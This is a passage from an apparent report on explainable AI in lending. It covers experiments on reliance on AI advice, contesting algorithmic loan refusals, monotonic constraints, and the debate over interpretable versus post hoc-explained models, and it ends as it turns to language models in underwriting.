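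The experiment is weak evidence about catching errors. Every participant received explanations, so it can't show whether any of the four styles is better than none. Rajhans also didn't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so people may have scored higher with some styles just because they agreed more often with a mostly accurate AI. Rajhans calls the trust figures "trust calibration", but they come from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, not whether that trust was deserved. Participants, especially novices, sometimes accepted the written explanations uncritically.

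Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, ran a better test of this. Their 57 participants each checked the same 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The AI was right about 14 and wrong about six. One group saw only the AI's verdicts. A second group also had a dashboard with feature attributions, counterfactuals, charts of how features affect the result, and a what-if tool. The last group could ask a chatbot, which ran the same tools and summarised their results in words.

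| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Own errors corrected | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Correct answers kept | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation seem to have improved accuracy. But a participant who accepted every verdict would have got 14 out of 20 right, or 70%. The dashboard group did slightly better than that, and the chatbot group did almost the same.

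The chatbot group abandoned 89% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, but took good advice only 48% of the time. They would have done better by switching at random. One reason may be that Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included alerts on which the AI was confident but wrong, so that participants couldn't use its confidence as a guide. This made the test harder than ordinary work, where low confidence is often a useful warning.

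Each group had only 19 people, and the researchers required experience with AI but not with drone security. The published significance results for reliance also look too strong for a sample of 57. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the drop in how many correct answers people kept is probably real, but the rise in how many errors they corrected could easily be chance. If so, the clearest effect of the explanations was to make people abandon correct answers.

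The researchers suggest making it harder to agree quickly with the AI. An operator might have to match the AI's claim to a trend in one of the charts before confirming a response. This would combine an explanation with cognitive forcing, but they haven't tested it.

### Chatbots and dashboards in other work

People often find chatbots easier to use. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, gave people with healthcare backgrounds a chatbot and a dashboard that explained the same model of heart disease. The typical participant rated the chatbot two points higher on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and how well they felt they understood the system. Trust was about the same for both.

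The tasks revealed misunderstandings that did not show up in the ratings. Participants had to find the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. On the dashboard, all five named the most important feature for the model as a whole, because the local and global charts appeared close together. With the chatbot, four of the five gave the right kind of answer. But one participant thought the chatbot's language model made the predictions, when they came from a simple decision tree. A doctor who believed this would judge the reliability of the language model instead of the decision tree.

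The researchers recruited ten people and excluded five because of the quality of their responses. Results from the remaining five can show that a misunderstanding happens, but not how common it is. The study also didn't test whether anyone could catch a wrong prediction.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) had a much larger sample of 134 industrial decision-makers, who used either a chatbot or a dashboard to answer questions about factory data. The chatbot group found the work less demanding, but this advantage shrank by more than half between the easiest task and the hardest. Neither group was consistently more accurate. Participants had no AI recommendation to accept or reject, so the experiment measured how well people find information, not how well they judge advice.

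Both studies recommend combining a chatbot with a dashboard. That seems sensible if the chatbot helps people find the evidence and the dashboard keeps it visible. The drone experiment suggests that the chatbot's summary should not replace the evidence.

### Trust is a poor guide to accuracy

In Rajhans's security study, trust and accuracy rose together. In the drone study, trust was nearly identical for the dashboard and the chatbot (4.20 and 4.23), although the chatbot group kept less than half as many of their correct answers as the dashboard group. With cognitive forcing, trust and performance moved in opposite directions. So a company can't use a trust survey to tell whether its staff will catch errors.

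Trust helps predict how often people follow advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who reported relying more on an AI also agreed with it more, though this explained only about 18% of the variation in agreement. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which trust explained at most 24% of the variation in reliance. Neither figure measures whether people were right to follow the advice.

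In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people could consult the AI's explanation or the underlying evidence. Those who used the explanations tended to report relying more on the AI, and those who used the evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence. Still, evidence may be more useful for catching mistakes, because an explanation describes what the model weighed and can look sensible even when the result is wrong. An underwriter who compares an applicant's recorded income with the applicant's payslips has an independent way to check the model.

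*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that explanations can increase the share of cases in which people rely on an AI appropriately, even if they don't help people spot its errors. Adding explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations encouraged people to follow the AI by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If an AI is usually right, encouraging people to agree with it in all cases will produce a small improvement like this one.

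Experiments may even overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The AI in the drone study was wrong on 30% of the alerts, so a participant who looked for mistakes soon found some. An underwriter whose model is wrong on 3% of applications could work all morning without seeing an error, so he has less reason to keep looking.

### When is a refusal wrong?

To contest a refusal, an applicant has to show more than an odd-looking explanation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) begins by defining what makes a decision wrong.

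A lender wants to approve people who will repay, but it can't see the future. It therefore sets a minimum probability of repayment, which the paper calls τ. Suppose τ is 90%. A decision can then be wrong in two ways:

- It is *normatively incorrect* if it doesn't match what would really happen, for example if the lender refuses someone who would have repaid.
- It is *epistemically incorrect* if it doesn't match what the person's true features justify. Let p(x) be the real probability of repayment among people with features x. The lender should approve if p(x) > τ.

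The lender doesn't know the real probability and can't be certain of the person's true features. It uses a model's estimate, p̂, and the recorded features, x̃, and approves if p̂(x̃) > τ. It can therefore make an epistemic error if either the model or the data are wrong.

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because its model estimates an 85% chance that she will repay, but people with her features actually repay 95% of the time. The refusal is epistemically incorrect, and the lender should want to reverse it because its own rule would approve her at 95%. For another applicant, the 85% estimate is accurate, so the lender is following its rule when it refuses him. If it refuses 100 people like him, about 85 of them would have repaid. Refusing those people is normatively incorrect, but nobody can tell in advance who they are.

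These definitions hold a lender to its own standards. An applicant who thinks that 90% is too strict, or that the lender should not use a certain feature at all, needs a different argument. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach partly because they expect people to negotiate most disputes out of court. A lender finds it hard to defend a decision that breaks its own rule.

### Why an odd explanation isn't enough

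Legal scholars have hoped that people could combine explanations with common sense to show that a decision is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea on three kinds of explanation. They argue that even if a person's common sense is correct, the explanation proves only that the model makes an error somewhere near that person's case.

Their most striking example is a counterfactual from a well-known set of German credit records. A model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 marks, but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. Asking for 38 marks less is not a sensible reason to refuse someone a loan. If two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

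(The researchers chose the most extreme case they could find, from a decision tree that they had let grow without limits. It was right about 68% of applicants, when approving everyone would have been right about 70%. A lender's tested model should produce fewer absurdities, but the logic is the same for any model.)

LIME, which describes how a model behaves close to one applicant, can expose a feature that pushes the score in the wrong direction, but the decision may still be right. Suppose a feature x runs from 0 to 1, the real probability of repayment equals x, and the lender requires a probability of at least 0.5. When x is above 0.5, a faulty model estimates the probability as 2 − 2x, so its estimate falls as the real probability rises. At x = 0.6, LIME would correctly show that the model has the direction backwards. But the real probability is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.8, both above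 the minimum, so the lender is right to approve the loan.

The *Anchors* method looks for a simple rule that almost guarantees the model's decision for similar people. In the German data, a second model refused all 83 people in the training records who had certain types of current account and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Suppose an expert is sure that the lender should approve such loans for people with good savings. The model was then wrong about the ten applicants who had good savings. This tells the other 73 that the model makes mistakes, but it doesn't show that their own refusals were wrong.

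One of the ten, by contrast, would have a strong case, because the expert's rule applies to her directly. The paper's general claim doesn't account for people in her position. But she could make her case with the expert's rule and her savings record, without the anchor, so this exception is only weak evidence that the explanation is useful.

The paper doesn't analyse ordinary Shapley values in the same formal way, although many US lenders use them for adverse action notices. It argues briefly that one version relies on the model's output for people far from the applicant, and so may not even show that there is an error nearby.

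### Ten good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision. One is that equally accurate models give different results for the same person. This can happen because developers make many arbitrary choices when they build a model, such as the random numbers that start its training, and these choices can change the results for particular people without changing overall accuracy.

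Suppose a lender trains ten such models on the same data. Six refuse an applicant and four approve her. If her true features justify a refusal, four of the ten models are wrong about her. If they justify approval, six are wrong. So if the lender had picked one of the ten at random, the chance of a wrong decision about her would be at least 4 in 10:

P(wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4

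The calculation assumes that her recorded features are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer one of the models. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the share that would approve her runs from about 12% to 74%, so the lender would have to train many more to get a reliable figure.

The six-to-four split shows that this applicant's refusal depended partly on luck. It doesn't show that she deserves a loan, because it can't settle whether her features justify a refusal. If they do, the decision was right. The model the lender has already picked refused her, and a majority vote of the ten would also refuse her. The split seems a good reason for a person to look at her application again or ask for more information, but a weak reason to approve her automatically.

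The reason the models disagree also matters. If all ten estimates of her chance of repaying lie between 88% and 91%, she is close to the 90% minimum, and the lender risks little by deciding either way. If they range from 60% to 98%, the lender's data don't support a confident prediction about people like her, and more evidence could change the result considerably.

An applicant can't run this test herself. Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to report such disagreements to the people affected, and to choose the comparison models at random, without regard to the individual. Otherwise a lender could choose ten near-identical models and report that they all agreed. Training extra models costs money, and each must meet the lender's fairness standards, so a lender may prefer to run the test only for disputed decisions.

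### Wrong data and missing evidence

An applicant has the most straightforward case against a refusal when the lender used wrong data. If she can prove that her record is wrong, and the lender's own model approves her once it is corrected, the lender can defend the refusal only by arguing that its model is unreliable. The applicant with 540 points, whose record included a missed payment that was her bank's mistake, was in this position.

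An error that makes no difference to the result is not a reason to reverse the decision, though the lender should still correct it. To find out whether an error changed the result, the applicant must be able to test a correction. The paper therefore recommends giving people limited access to the model along with their data, much like the what-if tool described earlier. A tool that shows applicants what to change in future (recourse) can also help them challenge a past decision (contestability), if it lets them enter what was already true at the time.

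The third kind of evidence is information that the model did not use. Suppose software flags a student's essay as cheating, and she produces her notes, drafts and version history. The flag may follow correctly from the features the software measures, but the drafts are better evidence of who wrote the essay. Similarly, a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month.

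The paper proves that using additional evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions if the decision-maker interprets all of it perfectly. A real lender won't interpret it perfectly. It has no model of how much a job contract changes the chance of repayment, so the applicant has to persuade someone. Applicants also choose what to send, so the lender will hear about a new contract but probably not about an expected job loss. An underwriter who takes every letter at face value could approve too many people.

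Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account works best when both sides want the correct decision. An applicant who knows she can't repay may still want the loan, and a lender may prefer not to discover its own mistakes.

### What explanations can still do

Huang and Grote (2026) are slightly more hopeful about counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and they hold that contestability requires only the first. This removes much of the apparent conflict between the two papers. The 38-mark counterfactual can't prove that the refusal was wrong, but any sensible lender would review the application after seeing it.

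A counterfactual can help most in cases of discrimination. Suppose a company learns that its hiring system rejected a candidate but would have given him an interview if he had been white. The counterfactual shows that the decision depended on his race, which is the wrong he is complaining about, so he doesn't need to show that he would have been good at the job. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside, so their argument doesn't count against this use.

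Candidates may not receive the counterfactual they need, though. Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and a company could tell the candidate that he needed another year's experience, which may be true and is much less embarrassing for the company than revealing discrimination. Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. A system might still reject a Black woman if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Three characteristics with two options each produce seven combinations to check, and ten produce 1,023.

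An explanation can also show someone which missing evidence to provide. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan called Yaojun, whose hospital's model predicts that he has a high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual explanation, his risk would not be high if he ate meat. The likely reason is that vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern may not apply to him. The explanation helps him see that his diagnosis is evidence against the prediction, but he has to know a good deal of medicine to make the connection, and many patients would not.

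A truthful explanation of a decision does not always reveal that the data behind it were wrong. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank turns her down for a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. If the bank tells her that she would have passed with a ratio below a certain figure, and she knows that hers is already lower, she can spot the mistake. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, which would not reveal the error. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

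They are right that the record is the more reliable check, because it works whatever explanation the bank chooses. But a long record, like the data that Colorado banks must show, is easier to check with the principal reasons as a guide, because an error that caused a refusal will often be among them. A bank could combine the two by listing every entry in the record by how much it contributed to the refusal. Aisha could then start with the entries that counted most against her and still find a mistake further down.

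Huang and Grote also propose letting people ask several questions of their own instead of receiving one counterfactual chosen by the company. A candidate who suspects that a personality test counted against him could check that directly. As with other what-if tools, the company would have to limit the number of questions, in this case partly to protect other people's private information. Most people wouldn't know which questions to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could help them, though they admit this would be expensive.

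### Who hears the appeal?

Their analysis assumes full automation. When an employee makes the final decision, the applicant may also need to know how the employee used the model's advice, because the employee could have misused a good prediction or corrected a bad one.

A right to human review usually sends the applicant's evidence to an employee like that, who is as open to persuasion as anyone in the experiments. If he behaved like the chatbot group in the drone study, he would uphold 89 out of 100 wrong refusals that he had at first recognized as wrong. Credit appeals may well turn out better, because the applicant supplies new evidence and the reviewer knows that someone has objected. But a lender can lower the risk cheaply by having the reviewer read the applicant's evidence and record his own decision before the screen shows him the score and the model's reasons for it.

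## When does the need to explain rule out a model?

A company has to give up a model if no available method can explain the model's decisions as accurately and quickly as the company is required to. This rarely rules out a whole type of model. A lender whose boosted trees are too complicated to explain can often keep using boosted trees if it uses fewer features or allows each feature to move the score in only one direction. These changes may reduce accuracy by an amount that depends on the data.

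### From scorecards to pretrained models

A late payment on a card the borrower rarely uses may be a much weaker sign of trouble than one on a card she uses constantly. FinRegLab gives this as an example of a pattern that machine learning can detect. Model types differ in whether they can use this pattern and in how easily a lender can explain the result.

A scorecard subtracts the same points for every late payment, so it misses the pattern, but the lender can read the exact reasons for a decision from the table of points. Some lenders build separate scorecards for different kinds of borrower. But someone has to think of the divisions and test them, and most sets contain fewer than a dozen scorecards.

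An *additive model* replaces each row of points with a curve, so the penalty for credit use can rise slowly at first and steeply later. The lender can still read each feature's exact contribution from a graph. An *explainable boosting machine* is an additive model that learns its curves by boosting, the same step-by-step error correction used to build boosted trees. It can include small tables for selected pairs of features, such as late payments and card use. The lender can see each table, but to give reasons for a decision, the lender must either divide the table's effect between the two features or name both in one reason. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when complicated combinations of features dominate the data, but stay competitive on small datasets.

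Boosted trees find combinations of features automatically. The model may add up the predictions of thousands of trees, which is too many for anyone to read reasons from. The lender can limit how many questions in a row each tree contains. If each tree has only one, features cannot combine and the model is additive. Two questions allow pairs, and each further level allows larger combinations. The lender still needs a post hoc method to calculate reasons, but with ten features it can compute exact Shapley values by running the model 1,024 times per comparison.

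Trees without such limits can use any pattern in the data. With hundreds of features, however, the reasons are estimates, and their order can change with the sample or when some features are near-duplicates. The lender keeps the model's accuracy and spends the money on testing explanations instead.

A neural network combines features into intermediate values, called latent features, and then combines those. Post hoc methods can assign each original feature a share of the result, but a latent feature often has no meaning that a lender could put in a notice. Some lenders limit the number of layers, or how many features may contribute to one latent feature. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that is meant to be interpretable. The network was as accurate as boosted trees on two datasets and slightly less accurate on four.

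Pretrained models for tables are the newest option. The developer trains a large network on artificial tables. A lender then supplies its past loans with their outcomes, and the network uses them to predict the outcome of a new application without further training. The strongest version of Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranked first of 89 methods on *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that such models are attractive for new credit products, where a lender has few past loans.

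Methods that only need to run the model, such as Shapley values, also work on a pretrained network, but TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million weights, so running it thousands of times per applicant takes a lot of computation. The lender also has no simple way to make a network that another company has already trained move its prediction in only one direction as an input increases. And because the prediction depends on the table of past loans given to the network, updating that table can change the reasons an applicant receives even if the network stays the same.

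Prior Labs found that carefully tuned conventional neural networks did better than TabPFN-3.5 on very large tables and on data from after the training period. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, though, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on this later data. Lenders always predict the behaviour of later borrowers, so a large lender should compare the models on its own loans.

### Where banks sit on the range

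Most lenders combine limits on the model with post hoc tools, according to FinRegLab, but the mix varies widely. Some severely limit complexity as a matter of policy. Others test during development how much each limit helps with explanation and how much it reduces accuracy. A lender may also require every effect to be a straight line in one direction, with exceptions for strong, intuitive patterns.

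Some models use thousands of features and others only dozens or hundreds. Banks tend to prefer models with fewer features, partly because each extra feature brings more data to check and makes it easier for the model to fit chance patterns in the training data. Non-bank lenders may be more willing to use thousands. Banks do not widely use generative AI for underwriting, or models that keep learning while in use.

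This account comes from large banks that build their own models, and it doesn't give the number of banks at each point on the range. It also describes a weakness of the older methods. If a developer has four overlapping measures of a borrower's card limits and puts two of them in a scorecard, anyone can see the points for those two, but the developer has probably kept little record of why they left out the other two.

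### A monotonic constraint, worked through

A monotonic constraint lets the score move in only one direction as a feature increases, which makes the model less accurate if the real pattern both rises and falls.

Suppose a lender divides its applicants into four equal-sized groups by credit use. From lowest to highest use, their default rates are 6%, 2%, 4% and 12%, so people who barely use their cards are riskier than moderate users. Under the constraint, the estimated default rate can't fall as use rises. The closest fit gives the first two groups their average, (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4%, and leaves the other two unchanged.

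| Credit use | Actual default rate | Constrained estimate | Decision with a 5% cut-off | Decision with a 3% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 6% | 4% | Refused before, now accepted | Refused |
| Moderate | 2% | 4% | Accepted | Accepted before, now refused |
| High | 4% | 4% | Accepted | Refused |
| Very high | 12% | 12% | Refused | Refused |

Say each group has 1,000 people. A 5% cut-off suits a lender that earns $500 when a borrower repays and loses $9,500 when one defaults, because that lender breaks even at a 5% default rate. In the very low group, 940 people repay and 60 default. The lender earns $470,000, loses $570,000, and is $100,000 worse off for having accepted them.

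A 3% cut-off suits a lender that earns $300 on a good loan and loses $9,700 on a bad one. Without the constraint, this lender would have made $100,000 from the moderate group. With it, the model is tidier, but the lender refuses all four groups, including 980 moderate users who would have repaid.

In this case, the lender can avoid both losses by giving barely used cards a separate feature and constraining only the rest of the range. Default rates in the other three groups already rise from 2% to 4% to 12%, so the constraint would change nothing. The lender could then give people in the first group their own reason, such as "little recent use of credit".

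A monotonicity constraint fixes only the direction of a feature's effect. The size of the effect can still depend on other features, so a lender using constrained boosted trees still needs a method for dividing joint effects among the features.

### What constraints cost on real loans

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets, using three software libraries. On the two largest datasets, with about 150,000 and one million records, the constraints reduced AUC by an average of 0.2% and 0.1%, respectively. The average loss was 1.1% on Taiwanese credit card accounts and 2.4% on Polish company bankruptcies. These are relative losses, so a 1% loss would take an AUC of 0.80 down to 0.792.

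The Polish data had about 10,500 records, and the constraints covered 41 of the 64 features. Koklev suspects that constraints cause large losses when they cover many features and the data are limited. Five datasets are too few to establish this, but the smallest is consistent with it. It had only 1,000 records, but constraints covered only four features, and the average loss was 0.3%, too small to distinguish from chance.

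AUC measures only how well a model ranks people. A lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk also needs the probabilities to be right. One measure of this is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise). Constraints worsened the Brier score by about 13% on the Polish data and by less than 1% on average on each of the other datasets. A lender that checked only AUC could therefore miss most of the decline in performance.

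Constraining features in the wrong direction reduces performance far more. When Koklev deliberately reversed the constraints, AUC fell by an average of 8.6%, and by 21.2% on one dataset. He advises constraining a feature only when there is a clear economic reason and the training data show the same direction. He would usually leave age unconstrained, because risk can be high at both ends of the age range. A US lender might still constrain it so that a higher age never lowers the score, to comply with ECOA's rule on elderly applicants.

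A small average loss of accuracy can also hide larger changes for individuals. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso describe a similar comparison on loans from the US platform LendingClub. The constrained model moved predictions towards the average, much as the four-group example turned 6% and 2% into 4%. Some low-risk borrowers, often younger people with higher incomes, now looked riskier, and some people who later defaulted looked safer. Accuracy fell in the second decimal place, a larger loss than Koklev found on loans from the same company. Koklev's version of the data had only eight features, three of them constrained, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

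### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that companies and governments should stop trying to explain opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. She mainly objected to explaining one model with a second that imitates it. If the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. Even if the two models always agree, they may use different features.

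Some of Rudin's arguments would apply even if the explanations were perfect. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is, and a judge needs to know that before adjusting the score. Rudin reports that a list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida, and anyone can see what those rules leave out.

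Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models make more mistakes, calling the supposed trade-off a myth for data made up of meaningful features, such as credit records. In her own work on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions by considerably more.

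Her theoretical argument is that many datasets allow a large number of almost equally accurate models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) sets it out more fully. Each possible model is a point on a map, and models that make similar predictions are close together. The argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a short distance. If the good models cover a large area, that area has room for many separate circles that contain only good models. Each circle has a simple model inside it, so many of the good models are simple.

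The argument depends on the area being large, and the paper gives a reason to expect this for loans. Whether someone repays depends partly on events that a loan application can't record, such as a later illness. The more such chance events affect the outcome, the less a complex model can gain from fine detail, and the easier it is for a simple model to match its accuracy.

The credit scoring company FICO released 23 features of past borrowers for a competition whose organisers expected entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues found an AUC of 0.806 for an additive model, 0.801 for logistic regression and 0.789 for boosted trees. These differences are smaller than the variation between test samples, so the three models appear to perform about equally well.

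Good models can rely on different features, however. The boosted trees depended most on an outside risk score, the logistic regression on the share of available credit in use, and the additive model on recent credit inquiries. A lender that chooses among them also chooses which reasons its applicants will read. An interpretable model makes those reasons accurate, but a different model could support other reasonable ones.

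Rudin suggested banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal was to require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### The replies

An explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. Rudin confused the two in writing that explanations "must be wrong" because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. An exact Shapley value leaves out a great deal, but it is calculated by running the lender's own model and correctly reports one average. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes a similar objection, that post hoc explanations have no formal connection to the original model. This is a good objection to stand-in models but a weak one to exact Shapley values. It is stronger against the estimates that lenders use when a model has hundreds of features.

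A second reply, from Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring's *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), is that people trust doctors whose explanations don't match how they really reached a diagnosis. The paper also cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the AI highlighted areas of the X-ray. An imperfect explanation is worth having if the aim is a better diagnosis and the explanation helps.

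This defence is weaker for credit. A refused applicant isn't using the reasons to improve the lender's decision, and US law requires those reasons to be accurate. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) proposes validating explanations systematically, as scientists do with fallible human judgement, and this approach fits lending better.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried to measure how much an explanation conveys. For each feature, they drew a curve of the average SHAP contribution at each value. They then used the sum of the curves to make predictions on new data. If the explanations had captured little of the model, these predictions would have been poor.

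| Average over 13 datasets | AUC |
|---|---|
| Complex models (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the evidence leans against Rudin. A company can keep the accuracy of a complex model and still give explanations that convey almost as much as an additive model would. But the remaining difference of 0.022 comes mainly from combinations of features, which a list of separate contributions conveys badly. The complex model is therefore hardest to explain in the cases where it improves on the additive one. The comparison also left out additive models that include pairs of features, such as explainable boosting machines, which might have closed part of the gap. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their test can't settle questions of audit, recourse or contestability.

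Rudin's strongest claim, that she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, was about her own experience up to 2018, so it doesn't establish what a lender will find in its own data. Her milder proposal is easier to defend, because a lender that builds a good interpretable model for comparison will learn whether it needs anything else.

### Why the gap varies

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found a much larger gap on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% within a year. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network had 0.792. On the FICO data, the neural network did slightly worse than logistic regression.

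The shape of the effects may be part of the reason. In Selbæk and Hammer's results, the complex models outperformed the linear one by 0.034. Allowing curved effects closed half of that gap, and a lender can explain curves exactly. Only the other half required combinations of features. Alcarva compared logistic regression with boosted trees and a neural network but not with an additive model, so we can't tell how much of the 0.058 gap requires an opaque model.

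The quality of the simple model matters too. Alcarva's logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.162, where lower is better. On data with a 15.2% default rate, predicting 15.2% for everyone would score about 0.129. The poor Brier score doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on ranking, but it suggests that the simple model could have been improved. Careful data preparation can also let a simple model use more complex patterns. For example, even a scorecard can account for late payments on heavily used cards if a developer creates a feature for them.

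In Alcarva's study, the more accurate model had a wider gap between groups. The *disparate-impact ratio* is a disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by everyone else's, so 1 means equal rates. It was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network. One method of reducing bias raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, still well above the logistic regression's AUC.

### What a gap means in money

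Given one borrower who defaults and one who repays, a model with an AUC of 0.792 ranks the two correctly about six more times in a hundred than a model with an AUC of 0.734. To see the practical effect, suppose that 3,040 of 20,000 applicants would default, that a lender approves the 14,000 who look safest, and that the risk scores of defaulters and repayers follow bell curves of equal width.

About 1,270 of the approved borrowers would default with an AUC of 0.734, compared with about 1,020 with an AUC of 0.792. With the better model, the lender would make some 250 of its loans to people who repay instead of people who default. If a default costs $3,000, the lender saves $750,000 before counting the interest from the extra good borrowers. By the same calculation, reducing an AUC of 0.792 by 0.2%, the sort of loss Koklev found on large datasets, would add only about seven defaults, or $21,000.

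These figures are rough, because AUC averages over every possible cut-off and a lender uses one. Two models with the same AUC can make different numbers of mistakes near that cut-off. A lender with its own records should count approvals, defaults and wrongly refused applicants at the cut-off it plans to use.

### Choosing a model by starting from the reasons

Developers often pick the most accurate model and then look for a way to explain it. A safer procedure runs in the opposite direction:

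1. List the people to whom the company owes reasons, what those reasons must contain, and how soon they must arrive.
2. Remove any feature that the company could not honestly name in a reason, even if the model is a scorecard.
3. Build a good scorecard or additive model from the remaining features. Also build the most accurate model possible, as a yardstick.
4. Compare the two on recent cases that neither has seen, and convert the difference into money and wrong decisions. If it is too small to matter, use the simpler model.
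5. If it is large, find out where it comes from and add only the complexity needed, such as a curve, a pair of features or a set of shallow trees.
6. If a model needs post hoc reasons, decide in advance how to test them and what counts as a pass. Reject any model that fails, however accurate it is.

Suppose a lender finds that unconstrained trees with 300 features would prevent 250 more defaults a year than its scorecard. An additive model would prevent 180 more, and shallow trees with 40 features would prevent 230 more. The principal reasons from the unconstrained trees change when the lender repeats the calculation with a new random sample, so that model fails the last step. The reasons from the shallow trees are stable, so they pass. If the lender uses the shallow trees, the duty to explain results in 20 extra defaults a year, compared with 250 if it had gone back to the scorecard.

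The first step can lead to a very different list of models in other fields. The time limit on a fraud system could rule out a slow explanation method but still allow an unconstrained model paired with a fast explanation method. A US developer of medical software can keep an opaque model if it accepts regulation of the software as a medical device.

### Alternatives to giving up a model

A lender whose model fails the last step can first try removing features. FinRegLab describes lenders that add features one at a time, or in small groups, and stop when accuracy hardly improves. Dropping near-duplicate features makes the reasons more stable and the Shapley calculation faster. But a feature with little effect on average may be very informative about a small group, such as people with short credit histories, so the lender should check accuracy for such groups before dropping it.

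The lender can also use the complex model only to review refusals. A scorecard makes the first decision. A neural network then flags refused applicants who seem likely to repay, and their files go to an underwriter. The network can help someone get a loan but can't cause a refusal that the scorecard would not have made. If the underwriter still says no, the lender takes its reasons from the scorecard and the underwriter's review. A regulator might argue that the network also played a part in the other refusals, since those applicants didn't get the review that flagged applicants got. A lender should take legal advice on this, and check whether the network fails to flag applicants from one group more often than another.

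This arrangement gives up part of the benefit, because the network doesn't stop the scorecard from approving bad loans. The lender could have the network send risky approvals to the underwriter as well. The underwriter would then need to find a reason in the file before refusing anyone, since "the network flagged it" doesn't explain the refusal to the applicant.

Finally, the lender can leave the decision to a person. Human review is slow and expensive, so it suits large or unusual loans better than thousands of credit card applications. It doesn't guarantee faithful reasons either. If Hatherley and colleagues are right that experts' explanations often differ from how they reached their judgements, an underwriter's notes may be no more accurate than a post hoc explanation of a model. The lender can test the notes in a similar way, by changing the cited fact in a copy of the file and asking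 the underwriter to decide again some weeks later.

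## Can a language model make or explain the decision?

A language model, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a loan file and write a page of reasons in seconds. Banks do not yet widely use such models for underwriting, but a lender could use one in three ways. The language model could make the decision and state its reasons. It could read the documents and fill in the features that a scorecard needs. Or it could put into plain words the reasons that the lender has calculated from another model. The applicant might receive much the same letter in all three cases, but the reasons in it would come from different sources and could be wrong in different ways.

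### One loan file, three designs

Suppose an applicant wants to borrow $15,000. Her credit report shows one missed payment and card balances at 80% of her limits, and she pays $1,690 a month on her existing debts. Her employer has confirmed in a letter that she earns $1,950 every two weeks. Her file also contains an old note in which a branch employee recorded that the lender had turned her down before.

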